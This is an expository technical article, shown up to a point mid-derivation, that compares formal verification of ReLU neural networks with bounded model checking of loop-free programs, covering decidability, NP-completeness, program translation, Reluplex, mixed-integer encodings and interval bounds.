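# ReLU network verification as bounded model checking of loop-free programs

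## What is being compared when network verification is called decidable and program verification undecidable?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it may receive. Engineers have long applied it to computer programs, and researchers have more recently applied it to neural networks. For ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, there is an algorithm that takes any network and any requirement of a suitable form and always returns the right answer, though it may take a very long time. No such algorithm can exist for programs. In the usual shorthand, network verification is decidable and NP-complete, while program verification is undecidable.

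It is correct that network verification is decidable and program verification is undecidable, but the two claims cover different classes of objects. The first covers only trained networks, each a fixed, finite list of arithmetic steps, while the second covers every possible program, including those whose loops never end. The contrast may therefore come only from what each class includes. A loop-free program is also a finite list of steps, and a trained network can be written as such a program. This leaves open how much of the contrast remains when networks are compared only with loop-free programs.

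### The network and the question about it

A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by a matrix A of rational weights, a vector b of rational constants, and an activation function f. The layer turns its input x into f(Ax + b). In a ReLU network, f is either the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each number separately, or the identity, which is common in the last layer. A ReLU is on when it leaves a positive value unchanged and off when it replaces a negative value with 0. Verification begins after training has chosen the weights, so they no longer change.

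One of Bollig's examples is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

    h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
    h2 = ReLU(x2)
    h3 = ReLU(−x2)
    y  = h1 + h2 − h3

This network computes max(x1, x2). The difference h2 − h3 always equals x2. If x2 is positive, h2 is x2 and h3 is 0, and if x2 is negative, h2 is 0 and h3 is −x2. A single ReLU would lose the negative values. The remaining term, h1, adds x1 − x2 when x1 is the larger input and 0 otherwise. For example, if x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.4, then h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0.4, h3 is 0, and y is 0.9.

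A verification query consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The question is whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Such an input is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) borrows terms from program verification, calling the restriction on inputs a precondition and the description of acceptable outputs a postcondition. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) require the input and output conditions to be sets of linear inequalities that must all hold.

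For the example network, let the allowed inputs be all pairs with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and let the forbidden outputs be those with y > 1. The property is y ≤ 1, and it holds because the larger of two numbers that are at most 1 is also at most 1. The strict inequality matters because the input (1, 0.2) gives exactly y = 1, which would be a counterexample if the forbidden set were y ≥ 1.

The answer is rarely so easy to see from the weights. Bollig gives a second network with the same layout but untidy weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), each close to the larger input but not equal to it. For (1, 1) it returns 1.0624, which is a counterexample to the property y ≤ 1.

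Queries of practical interest have the same form with more variables. Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In one of their properties, the precondition describes a slow intruder more than 55,947 feet away from a fast aircraft, and the postcondition requires the network's score for taking no action to be at most 1,500 (the system picks the action with the lowest score). Many requirements that people have for a network cannot be written in this form. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that the network would hardly be needed if someone could.

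### Decidable, semi-decidable and NP-complete

"Decidable" and "undecidable" describe decision problems. A decision problem is a set of yes-or-no questions, usually infinite, that share a form, and each question is an instance. "Does this network have a counterexample to this property?" is a decision problem when asked about all ReLU networks and all properties of the permitted form. The problem is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

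Checking ReLU networks is decidable. Bollig proves this by translating any query into linear real arithmetic, the language of linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers, for which a decision procedure has long existed. The result covers not only bounds on outputs but also whether two networks always choose the same class, or whether a network ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

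Decidability puts no limit on how long an answer may take. Complexity theory studies that time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard definitions. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the instance. The class NP contains the problems in which every yes instance has a certificate, which is a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The classic example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Such an assignment is a certificate because it is easy to check, although it may be hard to find. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time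 algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

The natural certificate for a network query is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. For example, running Bollig's second network on (1, 1) shows that this input breaks the property. Katz and colleagues used this observation in their argument that the problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange later closed gaps in the proof and confirmed the result.

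The certificate can show only that a property fails. No single input can show that the first network satisfies y ≤ 1, since a proof has to cover every allowed input. Deciding whether a property holds is in coNP, the class of problems whose no instances have short certificates. In papers that describe network verification as NP-complete, a yes answer means that a counterexample exists. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, in which case some true properties of networks have no short proof.

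NP-completeness is also a worst-case result. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, so an algorithm that tried them all would halt in principle but not in practice. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of networks of that size, because their solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search.

### What is undecidable about programs

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved it unsolvable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts. Suppose some algorithm H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program g that runs H on g itself, loops forever if the result is "halts", and stops if the result is "runs forever". Either result is wrong, so H cannot exist. The difficulty carries over to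 verification because an error statement placed after the last line of an arbitrary program is reachable exactly when the program gets to the end. The halting problem is semi-decidable, since running a program confirms that it halts if it does. Turing's result concerns the class of all programs. For a single program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always print yes" and "always print no", is correct, even if nobody knows which.

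Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the undecidability of halting to every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property. Computing the square of the input is one example. For any program a, we can build a new program that first runs a and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if and only if a halts, so an algorithm that detected squaring would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, too, is about a class of programs and implies nothing about any single one. Its proof needs a language in which a can be any program. In a language without loops or recursion, every program halts, so the construction no longer proves undecidability.

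Limiting the running time also makes the halting problem decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on complexity describes a bounded version in which the problem is to decide whether a given machine, which may choose between several next steps, can accept a given input within t steps. This problem is NP-complete, as is checking a ReLU network. Each instance writes the bound as a string of t ones, so it is at least as long as the run it permits. A network's description is likewise at least as long as its computation, since it lists every neuron that takes part.

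Bounded model checking applies this kind of limit to real software. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, then uses a solver to check whether an error can occur within that depth. If the solver finds none, the program has no errors up to that depth, but a further argument is needed to rule out errors in longer runs.

### How the contrast appears in print

Few authors compare the two results and defend the comparison. More often they state only one, or distinguish networks from programs for some other reason.

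Katz and colleagues warn that verifying even simple properties of networks is NP-complete, so users must expect poor performance in the worst case. They give this warning without comparing networks to programs. NP-completeness seems encouraging only when compared with undecidability.

Bollig writes that networks are "not a program in this sense" because a machine writes or trains them. He adds that networks, like programs, follow a precise sequence of instructions, and that formal verification can in principle handle them. How a network was produced is a weak reason for a difference in decidability, because a verification algorithm receives only the finished weights, whether a person or a training run produced them.

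Albarghouthi, by contrast, states that "neural networks are programs", but programs with almost no loops. The graph of an ordinary network has no cycles. Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences, appear to loop, but the number of rounds equals the length of the input, so it can be determined before the network runs. In a general program, the number of rounds may depend on the input in complicated ways. Sälzer and Lange draw a similar distinction. They argue that reachability in ordinary programs concerns the length of a connection, meaning the number of steps from a start to an error. In a network, the number of layers fixes that length, and what remains is the "width" of a continuous space of values. Both accounts attribute the difference mainly to the absence of open-ended repetition, which is also absent from many ordinary programs.

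In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) check networks as source code. They assembled 912 verification tasks in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They describe network verification and software verification as similar problems with two crucial differences: software verifiers must respect the finite number formats that computers use, and they must make assumptions about memory and external libraries. They mention decidability separately, in a footnote, where they say that software verification is undecidable in general but that they ensure their own benchmarks are always decidable.

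Taken literally, the second half of the footnote is nearly trivial, because any finite set of tasks can be decided by a table of the right answers. It is informative only as a claim about the restricted class of programs the tasks belong to. On that reading, verification is decidable for some classes of C programs and undecidable for others, and the network code belongs to a decidable class.

The result for network verification also depends on the class of networks, the arithmetic, and the form of the property. *Reluplex* and the proofs that followed it assume exact real numbers and linear conditions. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) lists results for other settings. Verification is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which store their numbers in a few bits, when the properties refer to those bits. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every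 problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. For some models of graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, verification is undecidable.

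## Can a ReLU network be written as a program without loops?

Yes, and the translation is mechanical. A trained ReLU network performs the same list of operations on every input, so a programmer or a conversion tool only has to copy out that list in a workable order. Each linear sum becomes an assignment, and each ReLU becomes an if-then-else. For the network that computes max(x1, x2), with inputs between 0 and 1 and the property y ≤ 1, the result is:

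    assume 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
    z1 := x1 − x2
    if z1 > 0 then h1 := z1 else h1 := 0
    z2 := x2
    if z2 > 0 then h2 := z2 else h2 := 0
    z3 := −x2
    if z3 > 0 then h3 := z3 else h3 := 0
    y := h1 + h2 − h3
    assert y ≤ 1

The first line is an assumption, which discards every input that violates the precondition. The last line is an assertion, which signals an error if its condition is false. A counterexample to the property is therefore an input that passes the assumption and fails the assertion. On the input (0.9, 0.4), the program computes the same values as the network, and the assertion succeeds because y is 0.9.

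Albarghouthi describes a network as a data-flow graph, which records the values that each operation needs but not which operation comes first. Any order that computes each value before using it gives an equivalent program, so the lines for h2 could come before those for h1.

Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, designed a small programming language for such translations. The language has no way to repeat a step. Its three basic constructs are the input, a linear map plus a constant, and an if-then-else that compares values with constants. ReLU(x) is written as "if x ≤ 0 then 0 else x".

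### The loops in real network code

Programmers rarely write out a layer line by line. They store the weights in a matrix A and the constants in a vector b, and go through the entries with for-loops. The first layer of the example would look like this:

    for i from 1 to 3
        z := b[i]
        for j from 1 to 2
            z := z + A[i][j] · x[j]
        if z > 0 then h[i] := z else h[i] := 0

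The loop bounds 3 and 2 are the numbers of ReLUs and inputs. The architecture fixes them regardless of the input values, so a tool can replace the loops with six multiply-and-add lines and three if-then-else statements. In each multiply-and-add line, i and j are known numbers and A[i][j] is a known weight. Dropping the terms with weight 0 gives the first program.

Schlüter later adds a for-loop of this kind to the language, provided its bounds are constants. A rule defines the loop by unfolding it into one copy of the body followed by a loop with one fewer round, so the language can't express anything new. A loop such as "while x > 1, halve x" can't be replaced by a fixed number of copies if x can be arbitrarily large, because the number of rounds grows with x.

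In a section titled "Where are the Loops?", Albarghouthi explains that the graph of a recurrent network represents an infinite family of acyclic graphs, one for each input length. A recurrent network that reads sentences therefore corresponds to one loop-free program for five-word sentences, another for six-word sentences, and so on. A property of sentences of every length concerns infinitely many of these programs, while fixing the length leaves only one to check.

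### Other layers, and the size of the program

Most other kinds of layer in image-recognition networks can also be written without loops. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, and each sum is an ordinary assignment. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, which takes three if-then-else statements for a window of four values. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which takes one more addition in the program because the earlier variables are still available. Batch normalization rescales values using their mean and spread. These statistics are fixed after training, so it becomes a linear map plus a constant.

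Softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, does not fit. We can leave it out at the end of a classifier, because the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability. Schlüter points out that we cannot leave it out in attention layers, the main component of language models, because the network goes on to use the probabilities themselves.

In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The unrolled program then has one multiplication per weight and one if-then-else per ReLU, so its length is roughly proportional to the number of weights. A convolutional layer uses each weight many times. Schlüter's example is the first layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The layer has 96 kernels with 3 × 11 × 11 weights each, or 34,848 weights in all. Each kernel produces a grid of 54 × 54 outputs, so the layer uses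 every weight 2,916 times, and the unrolled program contains about 102 million multiplications. Unrolling adds no operations to those the network already performs, but because the resulting program is so long, converters usually keep the loops in the code and leave the unrolling to the verifier.

### From a trained network to a C file

Manino and colleagues used this translation to build their benchmark of network code. They turned the trained networks into plain C with two existing converters. The converter onnx2c reads ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and keras2c reads models made with the Keras library. Both were designed for microcontrollers, which are too small to run a full machine-learning library.

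A converter has to settle details that the ONNX file leaves open. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, complain that ONNX has no formal semantics and that its documentation describes convolution in one sentence. ONNX also does not fix the order of addition in a long sum, which can change the result when the computer rounds after each step. The C file specifies one order, so a proof about it covers only that version of the network.

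The network code still needs a harness, which is a short main program that states the property. For the example, it would be:

    int main() {
        float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
        float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
        __VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= 0.0f && x1 <= 1.0f);
        __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= 0.0f && x2 <= 1.0f);
        float y = network(x1, x2);
        if (y > 1.0f) reach_error();
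        return 0;
    }

The first two calls each return an arbitrary floating-point number, so a verifier has to cover every value the type can hold. The two assumptions end any run in which an input lies outside the allowed range, and such a run counts as correct. The property holds if no run ever reaches the error call. This format comes from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, tools that check source code. A verifier that accepts the format needs no special support for neural networks.

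The C program computes with 32-bit numbers, so its output can differ slightly from that of the network over the real numbers. To measure one effect of this, Manino and colleagues translated 208 queries for which neural network verifiers had already found counterexamples, and ran those counterexamples on the C code. The C program still violated the property in 206 cases. In the other two, none of the known counterexamples worked, and the researchers removed both queries. They had no similar check for properties that the verifiers had reported as true.

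### Paths and activation patterns

A run of the program takes one of two branches at each if-then-else. With n ReLUs, there are in principle 2^n combinations of branches. Each combination is a path and also an activation pattern, since taking the "then" branch for h1 means that h1 is on.

Along a single path, each ReLU either copies its value or returns 0, so y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The branch conditions are linear inequalities on the inputs, so the inputs that follow the path form a region with flat sides. If this region is empty, the path is infeasible. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can determine in polynomial time whether a path is feasible.

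The example has three ReLUs and so eight paths on paper. Whether h2 and h3 are on depends only on x2:

| h2 and h3 | Condition | Part of the input square |
|---|---|---|
| both on | x2 > 0 and x2 < 0 | none, and impossible for any input |
| h2 off, h3 on | x2 < 0 | none |
| both off | x2 = 0 | the bottom edge |
| h2 on, h3 off | x2 > 0 | everything above the bottom edge |

Each row covers two paths, one with h1 on and one with h1 off. Above the bottom edge, y equals (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 when h1 is on, and x2 when h1 is off. Both are at most 1 on the input square, so the property holds above the edge. The bottom edge adds two more feasible paths, but the same two formulas give the right values on it, so the proof needs only two of the eight paths.

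Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, use a pair of ReLUs like h2 and h3, with the same input and opposite weights, to explain why some paths are infeasible. They translated a network with 19 ReLUs into a program with 524,288 paths, counting infeasible ones. Listing all the paths and then checking each one took too long. Checking feasibility after every layer made the task manageable, because if no input can follow the beginning of a path, none can follow any of its continuations.

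Infeasible paths seem to be common. Schlüter analyzed 3,000 small networks trained on six datasets and found infeasible paths in every architecture tested, with a larger share in deeper layers. Some combinations of on and off ReLUs are impossible because later ReLUs depend on earlier ones. For example, in ReLU(3 · ReLU(x) + 2), the outer ReLU is always on because its input is never less than 2.

The number of paths on paper also depends on how the program is written. One of Schlüter's examples is a zigzag function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back three times as x goes from 0 to 6. A chain of five if-then-else statements computes it with six paths, one for each straight piece. The ReLU version is a weighted sum of six terms, from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x − 5), and has 64 paths on paper. Again only six matter, because ReLU(x − 3), for example, can be on only if ReLU(x − 2) is on too. So a large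 number of paths on paper is weak evidence that a function is complicated.

### Which loop-free programs are ReLU networks?

Some loop-free programs cannot be translated exactly into ReLU networks. One example is "if x ≥ 5 then y := 1 else y := 0", whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 5. Over the real numbers, a ReLU network's output cannot jump, because the network is built from sums and ReLUs, which are continuous, and any combination of continuous functions is also continuous. A network can approximate the jump with a short ramp from 0 to 1 just below x = 5, but it gives wrong answers for inputs on the ramp.

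If x is always an integer, the ramp can fit between two neighboring inputs, where it causes no errors. For example, ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5) is 0 for every integer up to 4 and 1 for every integer from 5 upwards.

A program built from linear steps can be rewritten as a ReLU network exactly when the function it computes has no jumps. Schlüter proves that the programs of the small language compute exactly the piecewise linear functions, including those with jumps. Such a function divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and applies one linear formula in each. Arora, Basu and colleagues prove in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions.

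One direction of their theorem is immediate, because sums and ReLUs are continuous and piecewise linear. For the other, Arora and colleagues use an earlier result that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs can be built by adding and subtracting maximums of at most n + 1 linear functions. A network can compute the maximum of two values as max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The example network does this with a = x2 and b = x1, and h2 − h3 carries x2 through the layer. To find the maximum of more than two values, a network compares them in pairs and keeps the larger of each, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. Two layers of ReLUs are enough for any such function of two inputs. The theorem does not tightly limit the number of ReLUs, however, so the network may be much larger than the program it replaces.

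Every ReLU network can therefore be written as a loop-free program, but some loop-free programs compute functions that no ReLU network computes. The difference is larger if programs may multiply two variables. For example, the graph of y := x · x is curved, so no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce it.

The missing jumps matter less for verification than this suggests, because they can be encoded in the query. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10. We can give the network an extra input b between 0 and 1, and an extra output b − ReLU(2b − 1). Manino and colleagues use this expression in their benchmark because it equals 0 only when b is 0 or 1. The query then requires any counterexample to make this output 0 and to satisfy the input conditions x ≥ 5b and x < 5 + 6b. Together, these requirements make b equal 1 when x is at least 5 and 0 otherwise, so the rest of the network can use b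 in place of the program's jumping output. The network is still continuous, but the query has the same answer as the corresponding query about the program.

### Comparison with circuits

Hardware engineers have long verified combinational circuits, which, like feedforward networks, are acyclic graphs. These circuits consist of logic gates with no memory or feedback, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Listing the gates in order gives a loop-free program with one assignment per gate. Sequential circuits also have registers, which carry values from one clock tick to the next.

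A ReLU network can reproduce any combinational circuit on inputs of 0 and 1. Manino and colleagues give the expressions:

    NOT x             =  1 − x
    x1 OR … OR xn     =  1 − ReLU(1 − (x1 + … + xn))
    x1 AND … AND xn   =  ReLU((x1 + … + xn) − n + 1)

With three inputs, for example, the last expression is ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which is 1 if all three inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. So a circuit made of these gates becomes a network with at most one ReLU per gate.

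The reverse translation, from network to circuit, requires numbers with a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit value needs 32 wires, and gates can add and multiply such values. For a ReLU, the circuit only has to set every wire to 0 when the sign bit marks the value as negative. A network in finite-precision arithmetic therefore computes the same function as some combinational circuit. The real-valued network in the NP-completeness proofs has no such equivalent, because real numbers may need infinitely many bits.

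## How does bounded model checking work, and how do network verifiers differ from it?

Bounded model checking unrolls a program to a fixed depth and turns the result into one logical formula, which a solver searches for an error. A feedforward network has no loops, so this formula covers every execution. Network verifiers search the same formula differently. They first compute bounds on the input of each ReLU, then split the problem into cases only where the bounds don't determine whether a ReLU is on or off.

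### From a loop to a formula

The halving loop from the previous section is small enough to follow through every step. Here it starts from a number t between 0 and 8 and counts its rounds in c:

    assume 0 ≤ t ≤ 8
    c := 0
    while t > 1
        t := t / 2
        c := c + 1
    assert c ≤ 2

The property is false, because 8 takes three rounds to reach 1. A bounded model checker with depth k looks for the error as follows:

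1. Unroll the loop into k copies of its body, each inside an if-then-else that skips the copy when t ≤ 1.
2. Give every new value its own name. The assignment t := t / 2 can't become the equation t = t / 2, which only 0 satisfies, but it can become t1 = t0 / 2.
3. Merge the branches. After each if-then-else, a conditional expression selects the value from the branch that the run took.
4. Add the negation of the property, so that any solution of the formula is a run that breaks it.
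5. Pass the formula to a solver.

At depth 2, the formula consists of these lines, which must all hold at once:

    0 ≤ t0 ≤ 8,  c0 = 0
    t1 = (if t0 > 1 then t0 / 2 else t0)
    c1 = (if t0 > 1 then c0 + 1 else c0)
    t2 = (if t1 > 1 then t1 / 2 else t1)
    c2 = (if t1 > 1 then c1 + 1 else c1)
    t2 ≤ 1
    c2 > 2

The line t2 ≤ 1 discards runs that are still inside the loop after two rounds. The formula has no solution because c2 is at most 2, so the checker finds no error at this depth. The formula for depth 3 has the solution t0 = 8 with c3 = 3, which the solver returns as a counterexample.

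The checker can use either a SAT solver or an SMT solver. A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so the checker must first break each number into bits. An SMT solver accepts the arithmetic directly.

Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced bounded model checking in 1999 for systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits. Such a system has a set of initial states I and a transition relation T, which links each state to its possible successors. As *Loop unrolling* (2025) summarizes the method, the checker unrolls the transition relation for k steps, asks whether a violation can occur, and raises k if it finds none. To look for an error at step k, it solves:

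    I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and … and T(sk−1, sk) and error(sk)

In 2004, Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda presented CBMC, which applies the same idea to programs written in C.

### When "no error" covers every run

The depth-2 check missed the error because it discarded the run from 8. A checker can detect such gaps by replacing the assumption t2 ≤ 1 with an assertion, called an unwinding assertion. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) describes it as the negated loop condition, placed at the end of the unrolled loop. In the example, it fails for t0 = 8 because t2 is then 2. This failure shows that two copies are too few, but it is not itself an error in the program.

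Now suppose the property is c ≤ 3. The solver finds no violation at depth 3. The unwinding assertion also passes, because halving a number up to 8 three times gives at most 1. No run needs a fourth copy of the loop body, so the property holds for every run.

Lourenço, Frade and Pinto, in *A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form*, treat the choice between assumption and assertion as a trade-off. With the assumption, every reported error is real, but the checker may miss errors in longer runs. The assertion prevents missed errors, but the checker may then report an error in a correct program. Neither problem arises once the depth is large enough for every run.

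*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to a verifier for C, describes three verdicts. The tool reports "false" when it finds an error, "true" when it has fully unrolled every loop without finding one, and "unknown" otherwise. *CBMC* (2023) gives the example of a binary search function, for which six copies of the loop body are enough to satisfy the unwinding assertion. For programs with unbounded loops, CBMC is useful only for finding bugs.

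If t in the halving loop can be any number, no depth k covers every run. Raising k will still uncover any error eventually. But unrolling alone can't prove even an obvious property such as c ≥ 0, so the checker would need another method, such as k-induction.

A completeness threshold is a depth such that if no error occurs within it, none occurs at any depth. The number of states in a finite-state system is always a sufficient depth, because the shortest path to an error never visits the same state twice. For software, this number is usually too large to be practical, since two 32-bit variables alone have 2^64 combinations of values. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) looks for smaller thresholds for programs that step through arrays, so that checking only certain small array sizes would prove memory safety for every size.

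A feedforward network's architecture fixes the threshold. If we treat each layer as one transition, a network with eight layers finishes after eight steps on any input. The loops in its C code have fixed limits, which makes the unwinding assertions trivial. For example, after the last copy of a loop from 1 to 3, the counter is 4, and the assertion checks only that 4 is greater than 3. Ordinary C programs can also have fixed loop limits. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) mentions code for ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys, with loops that run over exactly 256 coefficients. When the verifier ESBMC confirms the unwinding assertions for such code, its guarantee no longer depends on the unwinding depth.

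### Keeping the formula small

Unrolling removes the loops but keeps the branches. Translating those branches carelessly, for example by writing a separate formula for each path, produces an enormous formula.

Another traditional method works backwards from the property. The weakest precondition of a statement is the least restrictive condition that must hold before it so that the property holds afterwards. In the example network, the property y ≤ 1 becomes h1 + h2 − h3 ≤ 1 just before the last assignment. Going back through the if-then-else for h3 gives:

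    (if z3 > 0 then h1 + h2 − z3 ≤ 1) and (if z3 ≤ 0 then h1 + h2 ≤ 1)

The property now appears twice, once for each branch. Going back through h2 gives four copies, and going back through h1 gives eight. Each further ReLU doubles the number of copies.

Leino (2004) points out in *Efficient weakest preconditions* that naming the repeated part and writing only the name in each branch would shorten the formula but not solve the problem. A theorem prover that works through the branches one after the other would still have to prove the named part in each branch.

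Cormac Flanagan and James Saxe published a better solution in 2001, developed for the Java checker ESC/Java. It first rewrites the program so that each variable receives only one value in a run. An assignment such as h1 := z1 can then become the assumption h1 = z1, as if h1 had held that value from the start. No statement changes any variable, so a condition means the same thing at every point in the program. Leino shows that this is what makes the technique work. For a statement S without assignments and a later condition Q, the weakest precondition has two parts:

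- S causes no error.
- Either S cannot run to its end, or Q holds.

Q appears only once, however many branches S contains, and the formula grows at most with the square of the program's length. Barnett and Leino's *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs* reduces this to linear growth by adding one Boolean variable for each block of code. Where two branches meet, it gives the program variable a new name, and each branch sets the new name equal to its own value. Bounded model checkers use conditional expressions for the same purpose.

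The program for the example network already gives each variable only one value per run, so it translates line by line:

    0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
    z1 = x1 − x2,  h1 = (if z1 > 0 then z1 else 0)
    z2 = x2,  h2 = (if z2 > 0 then z2 else 0)
    z3 = −x2,  h3 = (if z3 > 0 then z3 else 0)
    y = h1 + h2 − h3
    y > 1

A solution would be a counterexample to y ≤ 1. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input in the square. A network with 300 ReLUs gives 300 conditional expressions, but the solver may still have to consider many combinations of their branches. The methods below differ in how they avoid most of these combinations.

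### Reluplex: repair first, split later

In a general SMT solver, one part chooses a branch for each conditional expression, and another checks whether the resulting linear equations and inequalities have a common solution. Katz and colleagues found that this approach works only for very small networks. They gave four SMT solvers eight simple queries about two of their aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours. Two solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. They attributed these results to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is slower than floating-point arithmetic. Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight queries, each within 93 seconds.

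Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts with values that may violate some of the variables' bounds, and repairs the violations one at a time while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex treats ReLUs in the same way. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

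Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The goal is to find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5. The second ReLU now has input −0.5 and output 0, which is correct. Reluplex has found a solution without deciding in advance which ReLUs are on.

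If Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it makes a case split. It first assumes that the ReLU is on, and if this leads to a contradiction, it assumes that the ReLU is off. Each split tightens the bounds on other variables, which often determines whether other ReLUs are on or off. In the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused it. If eight splits are in force and the fifth caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the last three at once.

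For the property about a distant, slow intruder, Reluplex still needed about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours to finish 41 of the 45 networks, and it timed out on the other four. That is an average of about 37,000 splits per finished network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations.

### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

Mixed-integer programming solves systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly, provided we know limits for the ReLU's input. In the example, z1 = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. With a variable a that must be 0 or 1, the ReLU h1 becomes:

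    h1 ≥ 0,  h1 ≥ z1,  h1 ≤ a,  h1 ≤ z1 + 1 − a

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h1 = z1, and the first then gives z1 ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. If a = 0, the first and third give h1 = 0, and the second then gives z1 ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. For z1 between any bounds l < 0 and u > 0, the last two inequalities are h1 ≤ u · a and h1 ≤ z1 − l · (1 − a).

Solvers for such problems begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2 · h1 ≤ z1 + 1, or h1 ≤ (z1 + 1) / 2. This inequality, h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1 together define a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. If the linear program has no solution, the original problem has none either, and the property holds. Otherwise the solver may have to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

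In the comparison by Katz and colleagues, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three of the eight queries in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Its logs indicated that it solved exactly the queries for which it could avoid case splits. The encoding depends heavily on the limits l and u, because wide limits give a large triangle that constrains the ReLU's output only loosely. A modern verifier therefore computes tight limits before it calls such a solver.

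### Proving the example with bounds and one split

Most current network verifiers use branch and bound. They compute an upper bound on the output that is valid for all allowed inputs. If the bound is low enough, the property holds. If not, they split the problem into cases and compute a new bound for each. The example network needs only one split.

The cheapest method follows intervals through the network. With both inputs between 0 and 1:

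    z1 is in [−1, 1],  so h1 is in [0, 1]
    z2 is in [0, 1],   so h2 is in [0, 1]
    z3 is in [−1, 0],  so h3 is 0
    y = h1 + h2 − h3 ≤ 1 + 1 − 0 = 2

This does not prove y ≤ 1, because the intervals leave out the connection between h1 and h2. Here, h1 can be 1 only if x2 is 0, and h2 can be 1 only if x2 is 1.

The intervals still determine how two of the three ReLUs behave. Since z2 is never negative, h2 always equals x2, and h3 is always 0 because z3 is never positive. Such ReLUs are called stable. Only h1 is unstable, since its input can have either sign.

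Linear relaxation keeps the connection between variables by replacing an unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below its graph. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give the usual formulas. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u · (z − l) / (u − l), and the lower line is s · z for any slope s between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1) / 2, the same edge of the triangle that the 0/1 encoding produced. Substituting z1 = x1 − x2 gives:

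    h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2
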